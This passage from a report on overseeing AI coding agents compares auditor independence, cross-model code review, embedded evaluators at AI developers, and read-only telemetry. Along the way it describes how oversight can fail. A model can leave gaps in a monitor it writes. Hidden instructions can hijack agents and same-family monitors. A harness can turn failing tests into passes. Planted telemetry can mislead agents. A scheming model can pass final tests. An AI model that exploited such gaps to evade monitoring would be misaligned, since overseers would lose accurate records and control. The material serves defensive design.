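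| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Rewritten log | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal, different technology, hardware-attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, hardware-attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
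| Appointed by a regulator, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, an external firm that uses the audited company's own model family does much worse than an internal team with different technology and better records. This result conflicts with the common assumption that "external" means "independent".

However, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these parameters rather than measuring them. Nobody has established that two agents from one family share 90 per cent of their misses, or that internal teams report 60 per cent of what they find. When they vary the two values over ranges they consider plausible, the 5.9 per cent figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. Under a less generous assumption about fixed checks, the figure for the external firm with different technology falls from 77.3 to 45.8 per cent. They warn against quoting any of the figures as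 detection rates for a real system.

The model also leaves out faults that human auditors find themselves, so 5.9 per cent describes only the second agent's contribution, not what a whole audit department can do. It does not count false alarms either, so an auditor who flagged everything would score perfectly.

The zeros are more robust because they don't depend on either disputed value. They follow from the assumption that an auditor can't detect a rewritten entry in an unprotected log. This is a good reason for the example firm to protect its log before paying for a more independent auditor.

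The same exercise tests the rule of taking the lowest grade. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the lowest grade overstates the worst-case result in 26.6 per cent of the 64 possible combinations of grades, while the average overstates it in 92.2 per cent. Multiplying the three grades overstates it in only 15.6 per cent and ranks the audits slightly better, though it understates more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade mainly because it is easy to read and identifies the weakest axis. However, audits with an overall grade of 1 have worst-case results ranging from 0 to 51.6 per cent, so anyone who commissions an audit should ask for all three grades.

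### AI systems on both sides of the check

A firm whose agents write code faster than people can read it may want the same model to review that code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models reviewing their own drafts with models reviewing each other's on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could read and rewrite a draft but not run it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4 per cent of the problems alone. Reviewing its own drafts did not change that rate, because it repaired three and broke three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 per cent alone. Its rate rose to 84.5 per cent when it reviewed its own drafts and to 89.7 per cent when Claude reviewed them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, Claude's rate fell to 82.8 per cent.

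A different model is therefore not always a better reviewer, and a weaker one can do damage. Some of that damage came from letting the reviewer rewrite the program. A reviewer that can only raise objections cannot break working code, which is another reason to separate building from approving.

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested model reviews on 30 pieces of code and documentation containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song also acknowledges that some session records are unverified.

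Both experiments involved unintentional mistakes. The case for monitoring with a different model may be stronger when someone is attacking the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a hidden instruction that hijacks an agent will also tend to work on a monitor from the same model family.

AI developers already use models both to write code and to review it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. A Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But the company says its engineers wrote the code that contained those bugs, so the estimate mostly measures how well Claude finds human mistakes and gives little evidence of how well it finds its own.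 Human review has meanwhile become a bottleneck at the company, which will add to the pressure to rely on the automated reviewer.

The 80 per cent figure covers the whole codebase and gives no separate share for monitoring software. But a developer that builds its monitors in the same way will have a model writing part of the system that watches it. Something similar has happened with evaluations. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, quotes a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's testing. The post reports that Anthropic used the model to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. Anthropic itself named the risk that a misaligned model could influence that infrastructure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique, objects that the evaluators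 of a later model came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique adds that this does not show the model to be unsafe.

A model can unintentionally weaken its own monitor. If a coding agent writes a firm's alert for unauthorised downloads and leaves out one download command, another copy of the same model may later use that command when the usual ones are blocked.

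The firm can reduce this risk with modest effort. It can store the monitor's code where the coding agents' credentials give no write access, and have someone on the security team read every line before it goes live. This is feasible because the code is far shorter than the million calls it watches each day. A model from another vendor can then check the code for gaps. For the most serious actions, the firm can replace the AI model with fixed rules, which share no training with the agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that such a rule is still affected by any fault in a data connection it shares with the system it checks, and by any mistake in its specification.

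## Placing oversight inside or outside the engineering organisation

The people who oversee AI agents can work within the engineering team, in a separate internal team that reports to the board, as embedded evaluators, or as fully external auditors. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's.

### The four placements compared

At the example firm, the option closest to the engineering team is to have an engineer who builds the coding agents also review the monitor's alerts. This engineer may know straight away that a burst of deleted files was a planned clean-up. But the engineer's manager is also responsible for the delivery date, and if the manager decides that an alert isn't worth writing up, nobody outside the team will hear of it.

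A separate internal team would have to ask about the clean-up, which might take an hour, but it can report to the board a finding that the head of engineering would prefer to drop. Embedded evaluators have an outside employer but work at the company's desks and on its machines, so they can take a question about a log entry to the engineer who understands it. A fully external auditor asks for records and interviews and issues an opinion weeks or months later. That is far too slow to stop an agent, but it suits a conclusion that customers or regulators will rely on.

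| | Within engineering | Internal team reporting to the board | Embedded outside evaluators | Fully external auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything the team sees | Broad, if engineering cannot refuse requests | What the contract grants; at best, an employee's access | Documents, samples and interviews on request |
| Speed | Minutes | Minutes for alerts, days for inquiries | Weeks to learn the systems, then days | Months; often one audit a year |
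| Technical knowledge | Highest | Good, but fades without contact with engineers | Deep in their specialism; they must learn the company's systems | General, unless the auditor hires specialists |
| Pressure to conform | Highest | Moderate, because the employer is the same | Moderate, because they work beside staff and want to return | Low from day to day, but the auditor may want next year's contract |
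| Cost | Part of an engineer's time | Several salaries | Specialists' time, plus equipment and office space | A fee, plus staff time to prepare evidence |
| Who can suppress a finding | The team's manager | The board, or an executive who controls the team's budget | The company, as far as the contract allows vetoes or redactions | The company, by withholding evidence, or by keeping the report private if nothing obliges it to publish |

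Moving oversight outside the engineering organisation makes it harder for a company to suppress a conclusion but easier to withhold the evidence for one, unless the auditor has independent access to the records. A manager can tell an engineer to drop a finding, but can't do that to an external auditor. The manager can, however, choose which logs the auditor receives, and the auditor may never learn that others exist.

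### Boeing's delegated approvals and the nuclear inspectors

In aviation, company employees have long checked their employer's work for regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than most government staff could, but Boeing pays them. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US House transportation committee investigated how the aircraft had won approval.

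The committee's September 2020 final report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who answered, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a representative knew a cockpit alert did not work on most of the 737 MAX fleet but did not tell the FAA.

Boeing later changed the reporting lines so that business managers had less influence over these employees. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The example firm could make the same mistake by moving its monitoring team out of engineering while letting the head of engineering decide the team's pay rises.

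The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two of its own employees as resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant site. A long-standing rule limits inspectors to seven years at one site so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Federal regulations entitle these inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator must also give them office space and may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming.

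Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid to a thin inner lining. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion. NRC staff had known of warning signs, such as acid deposits, but did not recognise how serious they were.

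The pressure also fell on people outside the plant. The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let Davis-Besse postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to reduce the cost to the plant's owner. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, rotating the resident inspectors would not have helped, because officials above them made the decision.

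### From assurance levels to pledges of access

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's inspectors, and until recently most outside assessors worked from public information or tested a model shortly before its release. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence an audit can support:

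- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to trust the company's statements. The auditor can then assess risks across the company.
- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take fewer assumptions for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems and processes.
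- AAL-4 would allow the auditor to rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An audit based only on logs that the company could have edited falls far short of AAL-4.

Evaluators were trying to standardise what they disclose. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about those conditions and about their conflicts of interest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses AI models and their risks, was an early adopter, using the standard in its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May.

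Disclosure under AEF-1 can show readers how limited an evaluation was. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and in the end got four days.

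Anthropic and OpenAI pledged much deeper access in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access". Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The White House accord at the end of the month added a general promise of outside auditors.

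AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, tried to pin these promises down. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. The companies they assess may not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
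- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the board without a filter. The process for redacting a report should have a time limit and protect only specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a dispute.
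- Evaluators should have the access of a senior employee who does comparable risk work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several others run evaluation organisations that would gain work from the arrangement, but that does not make the conditions unreasonable. They resemble the conditions that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resident inspectors have by law.

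Under its own rules, Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and keeps sensitive information to as few people as is practical.

OpenAI published its own principles in September. As Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* summarises them, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts. Assessors should control their findings, while developers protect sensitive information. The principles differ from the letter mainly on access. The letter takes what a senior employee can see as its starting point, whereas OpenAI starts with negotiation between the two sides, in which the developer has more bargaining power.

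### What the contracts allow

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text.

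On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier get less information, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

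OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to internal risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
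| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the barred categories | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Redactions for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Editorial control, with redactions; no results on internal-only models |

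Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that of an employee. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. This arrangement resembles internal audit's reporting line to the board. It limits what managers can hide from directors, though the public may see less.

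*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule in Apollo's contract, under which Apollo cannot publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by employees, but when an employee gives a warning, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

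METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not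 on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

To learn what the documents leave out, an evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

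Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

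Both accounts may be partly true. An employee who shows an evaluator an internal document may be helping the evaluation and breaking a confidentiality rule at the same time. Which account is fairer depends on what the employees shared and whether they had permission, and the public statements do not settle either point. Either way, other staff who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably avoid them all.

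A company can reduce that uncertainty by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking. Anthropic's rule for METR does roughly this by letting employees speak as they would to a colleague, with named exceptions. At OpenAI, by contrast, an employee who has a concern but isn't on the approved list must accept that the company will learn of their approach to the evaluator before any real conversation starts. The retaliation condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter protects evaluators but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

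### When the audited company pays

The most common objection to outside evaluators is that the company they judge pays them. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. This appears to conflict with the letter's condition against other significant business. When NPR asked about the apparent conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it.

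Some evaluators refuse payment from the AI companies they work with. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that needs a company's access to do its work can feel pressure to please the company even if it isn't paid.

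The NRC's funding model is better. Nuclear operators pay the agency fees that cover most of its budget, but they can't choose their inspector or cancel the inspection. Whether the payer can withdraw the money after a bad report matters more than whose money it is. A common fund for AI evaluators, which Anthropic has endorsed, would work in a similar way if an independent body also assigned the evaluators. The example firm has no such fund, but its board could sign a three-year contract with an auditor that management can't end.

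The label "assessor" can cover quite different jobs. Goodfire, for example, studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to development than to assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

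### Whether access produces evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection. An evaluator may have a desk, a laptop and a login, and still be unable to support a conclusion. One reason is volume. Suppose an evaluator at the example firm reads 400 tool calls a day, or one every 72 seconds for eight hours. That is 0.04 per cent of the day's million calls. If ten of the million are harmful and the evaluator picks calls at random, the chance of having read even one harmful call after 120 working days is:

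1 − (1 − 0.0004)^(10 × 120) ≈ 0.38

After nearly six months of full access, the evaluator would probably have seen none of the 1,200 harmful calls the agents had made. An evaluator can do much better by searching for suspicious patterns, but the result then depends on the quality of the search.

In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they acknowledged was significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. This is a good reason to treat the findings with care, but the team itself disclosed the weakness, which readers could not have expected from an internal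 report.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a related concern about the size of METR's team at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. His objection is stronger against a general verdict on the company than against a narrow one, because six people could plausibly determine whether a particular monitor received every tool call during one week.

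A narrow question has its own risk, because the company may be happy to answer it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The evaluator or the board should therefore choose the question, and the report should list what the evaluator asked to see but did not get.

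### Closeness and distance

People who share an office for months tend to see things the same way, and evaluators may come to excuse what they would have criticised on the first day. The field is small, which makes this worse. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under review.

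Rotation is the usual remedy. The NRC can rotate inspectors because it has others to send, but there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so an AI developer that changed its evaluators every year might soon run out of good ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Embedding several organisations at once, as the letter proposes, also helps, because they are less likely to all grow comfortable in the same way.

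Developers also worry that evaluators who move between companies will carry secrets to a rival. Anthropic therefore keeps the METR team separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This separation protects trade secrets, but leaves the embedded team with fewer colleagues who could notice if it became too friendly with Anthropic.

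Evaluators kept at a distance can have too little time and access. Outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model can't reveal enough about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It wants outsiders to examine the training as well, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model that has learned to behave well under test might pass the final tests, but outsiders could use the training records to find out when that behaviour began.

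Placing oversight outside the engineering organisation does the most harm when a judgement depends on context, such as whether an unusual command was an attack or a clumsy repair. Some checks need little inside knowledge, such as comparing the amount of data the monitor received with an independent count.

### Which placement suits which duty

Approving changes and stopping agents depend most on speed and context, so both tasks belong close to engineering. An engineer on another team can judge a change within the hour, and anyone who sees an agent deleting customer data should be able to stop it without calling an auditor.

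A separate internal team is well suited to monitoring the agents because it can respond to alerts at once and ask engineers what the alerts mean. The head of engineering should have no say over the team's budget, pay or alert thresholds. The evidence from Boeing suggests that a reporting line to the board gives little protection if someone else decides pay rises.

The jobs of keeping the log and holding its signing keys can move furthest from engineering, because neither requires much understanding of the agents. For example, an outside storage company can preserve a record of a tool call without knowing why the agent made it.

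Embedded evaluators are most useful for investigations, which need both independence and detailed knowledge. At the example firm, the internal security team can handle ordinary alerts. If the monitor missed the event, or a senior manager may have hidden it, the board should bring in outsiders for a few weeks and give them an employee's access and a written right to talk to staff in private. A company that trains its own advanced models has a stronger case for a permanent embedded team, because its risks can arise during training, long before there is a finished product to audit.

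Internal audit is well placed to make the final judgement when only the board will rely on it, and an external auditor is when customers, insurers or regulators will. Either can use embedded evaluators' findings, but people who have spent months advising engineers on how to fix the agents should not also write the opinion on whether the fixes worked.

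## Building read-only telemetry

Even a security team outside engineering can judge the agents only by the data it receives. The example firm has to give the monitor read-only access and also stop the agents and their engineers from changing the monitor's copy of that data. A design can easily provide only one of these protections. For example, a monitor with no access to the agents' machines may still depend on a log that any engineer can edit.

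### Where to observe an agent

Suppose a coding agent tries to email a customer list to an outside address. The model's request passes through the model gateway, a server that relays traffic between the firm and the model provider, and reaches the harness. The harness may have to ask an authorisation server for permission to use the mail system. The operating system then starts the program that sends the message, and the message leaves through the network exit, usually a firewall or proxy. The firm can record something at each of these points:

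| Observation point | What it sees | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, tool calls, results, retries and human approvals | Anything its code fails to record; what programs do after the agent starts them | Engineering |
| Model gateway | Requests to the model and its replies | What a tool really did; requests that bypass the gateway | IT or a platform team |
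| Authorisation server | Permissions requested, granted and refused | What the agent did with a permission; actions that need none | Security |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, and whether each program reported success | The purpose of a command; work done on another company's servers | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| Network exit | Destination, time and volume of traffic | The contents of encrypted traffic, unless the proxy decrypts it; damage inside the machine | IT |

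In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and kept a second record outside the harnesses. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejected some of the model's replies, for instance when a reply contained several tool calls. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection, and this happened in 19 of its 28 runs in one set. The messages were missing even though nobody had tampered with anything, and a log of the model traffic contained them.

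A record of model traffic can also contain false results. In another test, Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it changed failing test results into passes before either the model or the log received them, and the record of model traffic contained the same false passes. The record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it included the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The firm needs both records because an exit code does not show what the program printed. It may also be able to use the model provider's own copy of the traffic, which the firm cannot edit. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their record exactly.

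The operating system is the hardest place to observe without interfering, because a sensor there often needs high privileges. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The sensor also shares a machine with the agent, which may be able to switch it off. Linux lets an administrator lock the settings of its built-in audit system until the next restart, so switching it off at least requires a reboot, which is easy to notice.

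OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes agents that run on a vendor's servers from those that run inside the firm's own program. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the firm cannot monitor the operating system and must rely on the gateway, the network exit and whatever the vendor discloses.

Testing frameworks can collect evidence more easily than the example firm can. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes one that takes all its evidence from channels the agents can't manipulate or anticipate, including snapshots of the environment before and after each run. The firm could take snapshots too, but they show only the net change, so they would miss a file that an agent created, emailed and deleted between snapshots.

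### What standard telemetry leaves out

The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines common formats for telemetry and calls the record of one operation, such as a tool call, a span. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording software should leave out prompts and model outputs unless someone opts in. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. A default record might therefore show that an agent ran a tool called "shell" at 14:02, but not whether the command listed a folder's files or deleted them.

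The same conventions let developers truncate messages or add code that modifies them before the harness records them. Developers also have to write their own recording code for tool calls that automatic instruments do not cover. These options make sense for debugging, but they leave engineering in control of what the harness reports.

The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had no official release as of 21 August. The firm should pin the version it uses and test the monitor after every upgrade, because a rule that searches for a renamed field will find nothing and raise no error.

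### Making the data flow one way

The example firm could build the path in five steps:

1. Each source (the harness, the gateway or a sensor) sends its events to a collector, a program that receives telemetry and passes it to storage. The source's credential lets it add events and do nothing else. Cloud permissions need care here. In Amazon's S3 storage service, permission to upload a file normally also lets the holder replace an existing file of the same name, unless the firm has turned on versioning, which keeps the old copy.
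2. The collector runs in a separate cloud account under its own identity. It waits for sources to send data and never logs in to the agents' machines, so it holds no passwords for them.
3. The collector can add events to the store but cannot read them back, change them or delete them.
4. The monitor has another identity, which can read the store but not write to it. It puts its alerts in a separate queue that the agents cannot read.
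5. Network rules block any connection from the monitoring account to the agents' network, and nobody keeps an agent's credentials in that account.

Dai and colleagues used a similar arrangement. Their two recording programs had separate database roles, and each run could reach the network only through a logging proxy. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The runs lasted at most seven minutes and the agents were doing ordinary programming tasks, so the results show that such isolation is practical but provide little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

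Even after these steps, the contents of the telemetry can leave a return channel open. If a prompt includes the password to the customer database, a monitor with read-only access to prompts could use it to change that database. The collector should therefore replace passwords and keys with a marker before it stores an event.

Engineers can create another return channel by using telemetry to improve the agents. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "Evolution Agent" that uses detailed traces to revise the harness. If those traces include the monitor's alerts, the harness may gradually adapt to the monitor. Engineers should therefore have their own operational copy of the data that excludes the alerts.

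Telemetry can also carry an attack on whoever reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and led AI agents to compromise the server clusters they managed. Filtering the telemetry blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. Those agents could act on what they read. A read-only monitor could be misled in the same way and miss an attack, but it could not damage the servers. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping an AI monitor read-only even when the firm trusts the people who run it.

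### A permission or a physical path

An administrator can change a read-only permission in seconds and change it back afterwards. If one engineering manager administers both the agents' account and the monitoring account, the separation depends on that manager's restraint. Separate administrators make the change harder, because an engineer who wants write access has to persuade someone in another department. The cloud provider's staff still have higher privileges than both administrators.

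A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, and no setting or permission can reverse the flow. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. NIST's catalogue of security controls lists such hardware as an optional addition to AC-4, its control on information flow.

With a diode, the receiver can't acknowledge a message or ask for it again, so the sender has to number its messages and often send them twice. A diode also can't stop harmful data from passing in the permitted direction, or a source from sending too little. For the example firm, which rents its servers, a separate account with separate administrators is more practical. A developer that trains advanced models on its own hardware has a stronger case for a diode, because an agent that exploited a flaw in the collector could get nothing back through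 the diode.

### Volume and roles at the example firm

A log size of 4 KB per event is enough for a tool call, its arguments and a short result. At that size, the firm's 1,000,000 events a day take up 4 GB, or about 1.5 TB a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Complete prompts would be much larger, because a harness often resends the whole conversation with every request. If each event carried a 400 KB conversation, the firm would store 400 GB a day and 146 TB a year.

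*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the content. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The firm can then store each message once and point to it from every event that used it. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues needed a second record 1.08 times the size of the harnesses' records but stored one 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. For the example firm, those ratios would mean storing 4.3 GB or 11.1 GB a day.

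The permissions could look like this:

| Role | Write | Read | Configure | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, gateway and sensors | Add events through the collector | No | No | No |
| Collector | Add events to the store | Only incoming events | No | No |
| Monitor | Alerts, in a separate queue | Yes | No | No |
| Security team | Case notes, kept elsewhere | Event details; full text only for an open case | The monitor's rules | No |
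| IT department | No | No; the security team holds the decryption key | Collector and store, once security approves the change | By automatic expiry only |
| Engineers | No | Their own operational copy | No | No |
| Internal audit | No | Settings, access records and samples | No | No |

A legal request to erase someone's personal data may force an early deletion. IT should then need the company lawyer's approval, and the store should record what it deleted and why. A storage lock can enforce the final column even against an administrator.

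### Missing and misdated events

Events often disappear when storage fails. A collector holds waiting events in a queue and, according to the monitoring vendor Dash0, drops new ones by default once the queue is full. The example firm averages 11.6 events a second, so a queue of 100,000 would fill 2.4 hours into an outage. In a five-hour outage, the firm would lose about 108,000 events.

The firm can configure the collector to refuse new data instead, but then a storage fault may back up into the harness and stall the agents, which would give the collector some control over a system it should only monitor. For most events, a disk buffer is better, and 28 GB would cover a week. The firm may still prefer a stall for irreversible actions, so that an agent cannot email a customer while recording is down.

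The collector's own counters can reveal some losses. OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry* lists totals for data received, exported and dropped, and Elastic recommends looking for gaps between the events a collector accepted and those it sent. Splunk's *Internal metrics of the Collector* advises against treating small losses as outages. That is reasonable for keeping a website running, but at the example firm a loss of 0.1 per cent is 1,000 tool calls a day. The counters cover only data that reached the collector. If each source numbers its events, a jump from 5,107 to 5,109 shows that one went missing on the way. If the source never recorded an event, the firm can detect the omission only by comparing two observation points.

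Sampling deliberately discards some events. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, an operator whose requests mostly succeed does not need every trace (the full set of spans for one request). The default keeps every trace, but an engineer can cut recording to 10 per cent by changing a setting in the application's environment, as Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* shows. A sampling decision made at the start of a trace normally applies to the whole trace. If each agent run is one trace, sampling at 10 per cent would lose nine runs in ten completely, and the chance of recording none of ten harmful runs would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

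MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* points out that a sampling decision made at the start of a run cannot account for how the run ends. It also notes that an AI agent's output may be impossible to reproduce, so rerunning the task may not recover the events the firm failed to record. The firm should record all million events and sample only when choosing which ones people read.

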